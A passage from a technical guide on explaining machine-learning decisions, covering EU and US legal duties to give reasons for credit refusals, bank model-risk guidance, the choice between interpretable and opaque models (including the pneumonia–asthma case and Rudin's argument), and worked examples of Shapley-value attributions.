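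The phrase "actually applied" matters to developers because an explanation fails, however clear it is, if it describes a different procedure from the one used. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was contrary to the facts. The information the company gave CK showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that the right would cover an explanation of such a difference. Developers should compute explanations from the deployed version of the model, using the inputs it received. They also need to store that version and those inputs, and to build a function that reruns the model with changed data.

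A company cannot refuse to explain a decision merely by invoking trade secrets. If it thinks the required information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person sees. EU law also does not allow the Austrian provision that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. A scoring company might therefore prepare a plain explanation for the applicant and a confidential technical file that an authority can use to check it.

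The duty can reach a company that never deals with the customer. In an earlier case about the German scoring company SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The threshold is lower under the Consumer Credit Directive because, as Górski explains, the credit assessment only has to involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. These provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

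### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty with more detailed rules. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or say that the applicant can request them. The lender cannot just cite internal policy or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

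The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if it would seem odd to the applicant. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

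Unlike the European texts, the commentary describes ways to select the reasons. For a scorecard that adds up points, a lender can calculate

*gap* = average points for a factor − applicant's points for that factor

and report the factors with the largest gaps. Suppose an applicant receives 12 points for length of credit history against an average of 30, 25 for existing debt against an average of 35, and 40 for income against an average of 42. The gaps are 18, 10 and 2, so a short credit history is the first reason and existing debt the second. The average can come from all applicants or from those who only just passed, and this choice of reference input can change which reason comes first.

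The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results. A developer can easily test this for an additive model by comparing the points it gives each factor. A neural network doesn't give each factor separate points, so a lender using one must find another way to show that its attribution identifies the real reasons. Before release, the developer should decide how to show this and how to word each input as a reason an applicant can understand.

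In Circular 2022-03, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, even if the model was opaque. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. In Circular 2023-03, the bureau said that lenders could not tick the closest reason on its sample forms if it did not reflect the real one.

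The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025 (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). It said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but it would not rely on the documents during its review. The bureau did not dispute their content in its notice, according to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The centre also advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court (NCLC, 2025).

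A final rule from the CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has since changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes: the rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be discriminatory because of its results, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. The duty to give reasons is not among the changes, so a lender with an opaque model still has to find the real reasons for each refusal, with less official guidance on how to do so.

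### Model-risk rules in banks

Banks also have to manage the risks their models pose to them. American supervisors set out their expectations in SR 11-7, a 2011 letter on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other main federal bank regulators, replaced it on 17 April 2026. Model risk here means potential financial harm from decisions that rest on a model. Explanations are therefore meant for the bank's validators, and ultimately its supervisors, rather than the applicant.

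Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. Part of validation is assessing conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. Validators can examine the underlying theory of some models. For others, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical. It doesn't define interpretability measures or set a standard for how good they must be.

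The guidance also describes "effective challenge", in which experts with enough independence and standing criticise the model and get it changed. For a credit model, a developer could give these experts the attribution, the test of its faithfulness and the results of a simpler model on the same applicants. If the simpler model does equally well, the experts can reasonably ask why the bank needs the complex one. Banks should also understand the models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code, so vendors would benefit from preparing this evidence before a sale.

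This guidance is not an enforceable standard. The Federal Reserve writes that departing from it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism, though regulators may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional machine learning but not generative or agentic AI. KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

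*Managing explanations* (2025), from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it raises the possibility of tighter limits, such as restricting them to certain exposures or setting a floor under their results. EASA takes a similar approach to systems with limited explainability.

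### Whether technical explanations are enough

Several legal and technical papers from 2026 argue that explanation methods do not give people what these laws promise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* credits Edwards and Veale with making part of this argument in 2017, when they pointed out that an accurate attribution does little for a person who cannot use it to contest or correct anything.

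Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when companies use them to satisfy consumers' rights. He argues that these methods grew out of developers' needs and that laypeople cannot act on their results. He cites studies in which even lawyers did not know how to interpret text that a method had highlighted as important. He thinks a bank should justify its decision as a court does, by stating the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument connecting them, rather than by describing the internal process that produced the decision.

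This criticism does not apply to much of design-time explanation. Górski accepts that engineers can use these methods to look for bugs and biases. He also cites European guidance that identifies useful information for developers to record before release, such as the categories of data the system uses, why they are relevant and how the system builds a profile from them.

His remedy, however, could produce persuasive reasons that the decision model never used. He suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the technical explanation, though he acknowledges that such models can state falsehoods. An American lender that gave a reason its decision model never scored would breach Regulation B, and a European company would have trouble calling such a reason a principle "actually applied".

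*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a more formal argument. It distinguishes recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and asks what to change, from contestation, in which she thinks the decision is wrong and needs evidence. Suppose a counterfactual shows that a lender would have approved a refused applicant if she had earned €50 more a year. She might reasonably think that she and someone earning €50 more should get the same decision. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be approving the hypothetical applicant, in which case it was correct to refuse her.

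Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods, LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, and Anchors, which looks for conditions under which the output almost always stays the same for similar cases. If the applicant's intuition about how the model should behave is correct, either method can show that the model makes an error on some case close to hers. Most models make such errors, so finding one gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular decision.

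They propose other evidence. An applicant could show that the lender held wrong data about her and that the correct data would reverse the decision. She could also bring a relevant fact that the model had no input for, such as a signed contract for a better job. Finally, she could ask whether equally good models disagree about her. If the developers had trained 20 models by the same process, changing only choices such as the random starting point, and 13 refused her while 7 approved her, then

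θ = min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35.

Either the 13 models or the 7 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from this set has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. Here "wrong" means wrong given her data and the lender's threshold for risk. The calculation assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The figure is also only an estimate, because it comes from 20 models. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to draw the comparison models at random and without regard to the individual, so developers could train and store them before release.

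These critics do not all agree about the law. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats the view that legal rights to explanation are weak because they don't require explanations to be faithful to the model. That view was easier to defend in 2017, when Edwards and Veale made the point, than after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court required companies to explain what they actually did, although it did not refer to faithfulness or set a tolerance for error.

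Other researchers are more hopeful. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals can better help people contest decisions when those people also receive procedural support. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the Act's duties into properties that an explanation should have, then ranks methods by their potential to comply. A developer could use such a ranking to choose a method and defend the choice in the Annex IV file, though no authority has to follow it.

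The Court of Justice said that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how different data would have changed the result, could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible. But it also said that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people contest the decision. If Freiesleben and colleagues are right, a counterfactual alone could be clear enough to meet the court's standard yet do little to help someone contest the decision. A lender can reduce this problem by giving applicants the data it holds about them and letting them test corrected values on the model. This is practical only if the developer has built that access and worked out how to limit it, since unlimited queries could expose the model or help people game it.

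## Choosing an interpretable model or explaining an opaque one

The first design decision is whether to train a model that people can read or an opaque one that developers will explain afterwards. A lender that has to give applicants its real reasons, for example, can do this more easily if people can read those reasons directly from the model. The decision is hard to reverse because the tests and the safety case will describe the chosen model. It depends on how much less accurate the readable model would be and how much of the opaque model's reasoning a later explanation can recover.

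### Additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) has one curve for each feature. To make a prediction, it finds a patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the formula

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, E[*y*] is the probability *p*, and g converts it to log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale on which contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline and *f*ⱼ is the curve for feature *j*. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression. Caruana and colleagues also add terms *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) for a few pairs of features that matter jointly, which engineers can view as heat maps. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), the additive model used in most recent comparisons, builds its curves and pair terms from many small decision trees.

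Their model of deaths from pneumonia has 46 curves and 10 pair terms. The curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Take a baseline risk of 10%, which is −2.197 in log odds, and set all the other terms to zero:

Age 50: −2.197 − 0.27 = −2.467, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^2.467) ≈ 7.8%

Age 86: −2.197 + 0.35 = −1.847, so *p* = 1/(1 + e^1.847) ≈ 13.6%

An engineer can also question details of the model's curves. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of insurance might explain the first, while the second could be an artefact or a sign that doctors treat patients over 85 differently. Error bars from 100 models trained on resampled data show how stable each part of the curve is. The heart-rate curve exposed a problem with the data. The dataset used 0 for both normal and unmeasured rates,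 so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, and the model can't distinguish a normal rate from a missing one.

The engineer edits the model by flattening a curve to zero or redrawing part of it. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so flattening one leaves the average score unchanged. The engineer still has to check related features, because after the asthma curve is deleted, the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease may still contain part of the same pattern.

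Correlated features can also make a curve misleading. Suppose two oxygen sensors always gave the same reading *x* in the training data. Contributions of 0.4*x* and 0 would produce the same predictions as 0.2*x* and 0.2*x*, or as 1.0*x* and −0.6*x*. With the last pair, the second sensor's curve seems to show that a higher reading lowers the risk, but it only cancels part of the first sensor's contribution. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining can change the other curves, and that none of the curves shows cause and effect.

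Additive models also become unreadable as features accumulate. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the researchers' model had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. They point out that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. This helps a doctor with a single prediction, but an assessor reviewing the whole model at two minutes per term would need more than 130 hours.

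### The pneumonia case

The pneumonia model came from a project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting a patient's probability of death. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Here, AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor.

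Another method in the project learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. The data recorded what happened after this care, but the model was supposed to help decide who should receive it. If hospitals had followed the rule, they would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

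The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew how to repair it, for instance by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried about what else the networks might have learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective, and nobody would have known. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy, because they could correct the asthma effect by changing one weight.

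Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues took data on 14,199 patients from the same project, trained their additive model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352. The model's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. They suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, the researchers believe that the 1990s network had also learned to treat chest pain and heart disease as protective. Nobody thought to look for this because the rule learner had produced no rules about either.

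Ordinary testing would not have found these faults, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model with these faults scores better on the test set. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under current care, but not for treatment decisions.

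The additive model was also no less accurate than the other models. With the pair terms, its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests (which combine many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, and the researchers report no confidence intervals.

Engineers today could learn more from the neural network than the original team did. They could switch the asthma entry on and off for every patient, average the change in the score, and repeat the test for the other features. This would probably have revealed the effects of asthma and chest pain, but it wouldn't reliably find an effect that appears only in a particular combination of features. The additive model combines features only in ten pairs, and a clinician can inspect them all.

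### Rule lists and concept bottlenecks

A sparse rule list is a short chain of if-then statements. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list in data from Florida by minimising

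(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01 and there are 7,000 training cases, an extra rule has to correct the predictions for at least 70 of them to be worth adding. Finding the best list is computationally hard because there are so many possible lists, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

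Rule lists have sharp cutoffs. This list gives different predictions for a 23-year-old with two prior offences and a 24-year-old with the same record. Long lists are also harder to read than they look, because the fortieth rule applies only to people who matched none of the previous 39. When features are correlated, a small change in the data can replace one rule with another that is equally accurate, so the reasons for a decision can change between versions of the model.

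These models need features that mean something to a person, which a single pixel does not. For images, developers can use a concept bottleneck model, which works in two stages:

image → scores for named concepts → output

For a chest X-ray, the concepts might be fluid around the lung, a collapsed lobe and signs of infection. Developers train the first stage with radiologists' labels for each concept. The second stage predicts the patient's risk from the concept scores alone. If the second stage is additive, an assessor can read it like any other additive model. A radiologist who disagrees with a concept score can correct it and see how the predicted risk changes. The first stage remains an opaque network, so its concept scores still need testing.

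A weakness specific to this design is leakage, in which concept scores carry information other than the named concept. Suppose the network scores fluid at 0.91 when a portable machine took the X-ray and 0.94 otherwise. Both scores mean "fluid present" to a radiologist, but the second stage can use the difference to identify the machine, and sicker patients are more likely to have had a portable X-ray. Developers can look for leakage by replacing the scores with yes-or-no values. If accuracy drops sharply, the scores may have carried other information, though some of the drop may come from losing legitimate information about how certain the network was. Training the two stages separately removes the training pressure to encode extra information in the scores.

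Concept bottlenecks also share the problems of other interpretable models. Two hundred concepts are as hard to review as two hundred features. If fluid and infection usually occur together, the network may learn to detect one and report both. If the list omits a concept that matters, the model either loses accuracy or becomes more likely to leak the missing information through its scores for other concepts.

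### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that explaining opaque ones can do serious harm. One of her premises is that "Explanations must be wrong". She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the original. If the second model matched the original perfectly, the original would be unnecessary. If it doesn't, it is wrong for some inputs (one in ten, if it agrees with the original 90% of the time), and users can't tell in advance which ones.

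A second model fitted to explain an opaque one may match almost all of its predictions while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores even if COMPAS does not use it. She prefers to call such results "summaries of predictions".

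She also thinks engineers seldom need to take this risk, because opaque models often have no advantage on structured data with meaningful features. The three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but Rudin's group entered an additive model that performed as well and won a prize. In her work on New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, then finding and correcting errors in the data.

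The claim that explanations must be wrong is strongest for explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly true. For example, if engineers remove an aircraft from an image and the detection disappears, they have shown how the detector responds to that change without imitating the detector. Even an imperfect imitation can be useful evidence if the developer measures how often and where it fails.

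McDermid and colleagues reply that developers may legitimately trade some explainability for performance. If people must understand the model, developers may be limited to interpretable models, which might not perform well enough. They doubt that a driver could use an explanation given while an automated car is moving. A more powerful model might therefore be justifiable if investigators can explain its behaviour after an incident.

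*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns a set of explanations into a predictor and measures how much accuracy is lost. The best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM, and the predictor built from explanations came close to the opaque model. The paper concludes that an opaque model with explanations works well on its datasets. However, its GAM used smooth spline curves, which Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from trees. The predictor could also match the opaque model's outputs for different reasons, as in Rudin's COMPAS example. During development, the researchers found that reading the wrong field in the explanation software reversed every explanation from one method. This supports Rudin's point that a team using an opaque model with explanations must debug both.

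### How large the accuracy gap is

Rudin made her claim about accuracy before tabular foundation models existed. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table with some answers known, the network predicts the missing ones without further training. Its predictions depend on the rows with known answers as well as the case being predicted, so an explanation has to cover both.

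Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared average accuracy on four collections of datasets, allowing each model at most 1,600 training rows:

| Model | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, a foundation model | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
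| CatBoost, boosted trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM, an additive model | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The EBM was within 2 points of CatBoost in all four collections and slightly ahead in one, but it trailed the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. The small training sets probably favour the foundation model, which has already learned from other tables.

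TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means an expected win in 91% of comparisons. In the original *TabArena* paper (2025), the best explainable boosting machine (EBM) scored 1,292 and tuned LightGBM, another boosted-tree method, scored 1,532. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which promotes its own foundation model, includes a later ranking of 99 methods, in which the leading foundation model scores 1,957, LightGBM 1,411 and the EBM 1,254. At those ratings, the EBM should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to the foundation model on about 98%.

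Elo counts wins, however small. To measure their size, TabArena uses what *TabPFN-3* (2026), another foundation model's technical report, defines as

improvability = (model's error − best error) / model's error

averaged over datasets. For the EBM it is 20.6%. If error means one minus AUC, an EBM with an AUC of 0.90 would have a rival at about 0.92. This overstates what a developer would gain by switching to any single model, because the best method differs from one dataset to the next.

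On some problems, interpretable models perform almost as well as opaque ones. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the average AUC on 24 real datasets was 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and 0.9094 for LightGBM. But the EBM's average score on the paper's measure of complexity was 2,278, so it may not really be interpretable. The paper's own, more compact models had lower AUCs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares many interpretable models and advises developers to choose according to their data. EBMs and models that search for a short equation did best on its regression tasks, where the output is a number.

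So Rudin's claim still holds up fairly well against boosted trees, but less well against foundation models. Some researchers are trying to combine interpretable models with foundation models. GAMformer, described in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), uses a foundation model to produce the curves of a GAM. Eisenberg and colleagues fit a simple linear model to a foundation model's predictions, then correct it for each new case using similar training cases that the foundation model selects. Their method was 0.3 to 1.6 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The feature contributions add up exactly to the linear score, but they don't show how a feature affected the choice of similar cases, so a feature with a contribution of zero may still have changed the prediction.

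For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images, such as the throat of a particular sparrow species, and add up the similarities. She reports that these prototype networks are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. Her evidence dates from 2018, includes work by her own group and uses tasks such as identifying birds. It doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, a similar design would lose in a scan reader or pedestrian detector built today, so developers would have to measure that themselves. They should also check the comparisons, since a patch that looks like a sparrow's throat to a person may match the prototype for another reason, such as its background colour.

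### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Rudin's explanation for why accurate interpretable models so often exist is the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is close to the best:

R(ε) = {*f* : error(*f*) ≤ lowest error + ε}

Data are finite, so many different models may fit them about equally well. If these models are numerous and varied, at least one is probably simple enough for a person to understand. This reasoning makes such a model plausible but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and Rudin acknowledges that it may be hard to find.

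By the same argument, accuracy can't settle which model's reasons are right. McDermid and colleagues' two ventilator networks were almost equally accurate but relied on age and gender to different degrees. Two models that are each right in 87% of cases can disagree in up to 26% if they make their mistakes on different people. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports such differences in a heart-disease study. An EBM scored 0.8430 and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.8440, yet the EBM's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, compared with about 0.99 for tree-based models.

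An interpretable additive model's curves accurately describe that model, but another additive model with the same accuracy might have different curves. Developers can train several models on resampled data and check which reasons appear in all of them. If sedation matters in every model but age matters in only half, developers can choose whether to use a model that relies on age, and can prefer one whose reasons clinicians would defend.

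### Making and recording the choice

Developers should start by fitting several interpretable models, taking as much care over features and tuning as they do with the opaque model. If they compare a hastily built decision tree with a carefully tuned network, they will learn little about how much performance they would lose by choosing an interpretable model. Jia and colleagues compared six models for the ventilator task.

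The next step is to measure the gap on the same test cases. Suppose that a hospital tests two pneumonia models on 10,000 patients. In 240 cases only the opaque model is right, and in 180 only the additive model is. The gap is (240 − 180)/10,000 = 0.6 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(240 + 180 − 60²/10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.2 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. It covers only the chance variation in which patients were chosen for testing, so the team should also repeat the training with different random starting points. The heart-disease study set a margin of 0.005 before comparing its models, and found that no alternative beat the EBM by more than that. Setting the margin in advance prevents a team from deciding afterwards that whatever gap it found is acceptable.

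The team then has to work out how much harm the accuracy gap would cause. Suppose the additive model's 60 extra errors are 15 high-risk patients sent home and 45 unnecessary admissions, and clinicians consider sending a high-risk patient home 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The extra errors then amount to 15 × 20 + 45 = 345 units of harm for every 10,000 patients. The team compares this with the harm from a wrong reason that it might miss in the opaque model. If a pattern like the asthma one would send 40 more high-risk patients home, it would cause 800 units of harm. To justify choosing the opaque model on these figures, the team would have to believe that the chance of missing such a pattern is below 345/800, or about 43%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely. Some of the opaque model's lead in accuracy may also come from patterns that clinicians would have deleted had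 they seen them.

Finally, the team records the candidate models, the performance gap with its uncertainty interval, the estimate of harm and the reason for its choice. Rudin proposes that companies selling opaque models for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. Her stronger proposal would bar them from deploying an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. A developer can include the comparison in its own safety case without either rule. The record should also state when to reconsider the decision, for example if a new interpretable method comes within the agreed margin.

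## Computing feature attributions and counterfactuals

Common methods for explaining an opaque model include counterfactual search and three feature attribution methods: Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients. Two teams can apply these methods correctly to the same prediction and still report different main reasons for it, because the methods compute different things and have settings that affect the result.

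A small credit model is enough to show how this happens. A lender calculates a risk score as

score = 10 + 20*A* + 10*B* + 30*AB*

*A* is 1 if the applicant has no savings and 0 otherwise. *B* is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The lender refuses anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with neither problem scores 10, one who only lacks savings scores 30, and one who has only missed a payment scores 20. The applicant in this example has both problems and scores 70.

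The last term in the formula is an interaction, which adds 30 points only when both problems occur. An attribution has to divide those points between *A* and *B*, but the model doesn't determine how.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. In machine learning, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of attribution methods that is based on Shapley values and has its own software.

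An engineer needs the model, the input to explain and a reference input, which is the input or distribution of inputs that serves as the comparison. Starting from the reference, the engineer switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values and notes how much the output changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order of the switches, so the engineer averages them over every possible order. For feature *i* out of *M* features, this gives

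φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*M* − |S| − 1)! / *M*!] × [v(S ∪ {*i*}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set of features S that excludes *i*. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the reference's values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

Suppose the reference is an applicant with savings and no missed payments, who scores 10:

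*A* first: 10 → 30 → 70, so *A* adds 20 and *B* adds 40

*B* first: 10 → 20 → 70, so *B* adds 10 and *A* adds 50

*A* = (20 + 50)/2 = 35

*B* = (10 + 40)/2 = 25

Having no savings is therefore the main reason for the high score. The two values add up to 60, the whole difference between this applicant and the reference. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They present Shapley values as the only additive attribution that has this property, gives no credit to missing features, and never lowers a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more.

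The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features, because *M* features have 2ᴹ combinations. The ventilator network has 25 features, which give about 33.5 million combinations. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, evaluates a sample of combinations and uses a weighted linear regression to estimate all the Shapley values at once. The regression gives the most weight to combinations with almost none or almost all of the applicant's values. With 25 features, a combination containing one of the applicant's values has a weight of 0.04, and one containing 12 has a weight of about 0.00000003. TreeSHAP, a faster version for decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to avoid most of this computation.

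For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature can be calculated without sampling, by multiplying the feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. A lender with an additive scorecard may already make this calculation with the sign reversed, because the commentary on Regulation B describes subtracting the applicant's points from the average points.

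### How the reference input changes the main reason

Now suppose that the lender compares the applicant with its whole population of applicants. In this population 90% have no savings and 10% have missed a payment, and the two problems occur independently. The average score is 31.7. When the engineer fixes only some of the applicant's values and averages over the population for the rest, the scores are

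*A* fixed: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34

*B* fixed: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 70 = 65

Averaging over the two orders as before gives

*A* = [(34 − 31.7) + (70 − 65)]/2 = 3.65

*B* = [(65 − 31.7) + (70 − 34)]/2 = 34.65

The missed payment is now the main reason, and the lack of savings hardly counts, even though the model and the applicant are the same as before.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a result that makes the reversal easier to understand. An attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against each of its members. The credit population has four kinds of member:

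| Reference applicant | Share of population | Credit to *A* (no savings) | Credit to *B* (missed payment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 9% | 35 | 25 |
| No savings only | 81% | 0 | 40 |
| Missed payment only | 1% | 50 | 0 |
| Both problems | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | 100% | 3.65 | 34.65 |

A feature with a common value can have a small attribution even if the model relies on it strongly. Most people in the population also lack savings, so lacking savings can't explain why this applicant scores worse than they do. Yet giving this applicant savings would lower the score by 50 points. An assessor could easily misread the small attribution as evidence that the model barely uses savings.

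Large effects can also cancel out in the average. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction by a model of hourly bicycle rentals, and the average attribution to the hour of the day was tiny. Yet the hour had the largest effect in more than 60% of the individual comparisons, raising the prediction in some and lowering it in others. Engineers should look at the spread of the individual attributions as well as their average.

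Merrick and Taly recommend deciding what to compare a case with, then choosing the reference to match. They trained a loan model on Lending Club data and examined a high-income borrower whom the model would refuse. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared only with accepted applicants, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution both times, at 0.10 and 0.11. The comparison with accepted applicants is more relevant for a lender that has to give reasons for a refusal, because it leaves out others who were refused.

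*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests giving the reference the same values as the applicant for features the applicant cannot change, so that those features receive no attribution. In the credit example, the reference would be someone who has also missed a payment but has savings, so all 50 points of the difference would be attributed to savings. This is useful advice for the applicant, but it would mislead an assessor who wanted to know whether the model relies on missed payments.

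Engineers often estimate an attribution from a sample of the population, which adds random error. With 100 reference cases, Merrick and Taly's 95% interval for the attribution to hour of day ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. They noted that the official Kernel SHAP software displayed a warning when a user supplied more than 100 reference cases. A team that followed the warning could have reported an attribution that was mostly noise.

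### Missing features and correlated inputs

Most models can't accept a blank input, so an engineer who removes a feature has to replace its value. The replacement can be a fixed value from a single reference case, or values drawn from the population. The interventional approach draws values without regard to the remaining features. The conditional approach draws them only from cases that match the one being explained on those features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach, but assumed that features are independent to make the calculation practical. Under that assumption, the two approaches give the same answer.

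Real features are often correlated. Suppose that everyone in the lender's data who has missed a payment also has no savings. The interventional approach will still create applicants with a missed payment and savings, and use the model's scores for them, even though nothing in the training data determined those scores. If the model gave such an applicant 60 instead of 20, its output for every real applicant would be unchanged. But against the reference with neither problem, the credit to *A* would fall from 35 to 15 and the credit to *B* would rise from 25 to 45. The main reason would change from *A* to *B* because of a score for a kind of applicant who doesn't occur in the data.

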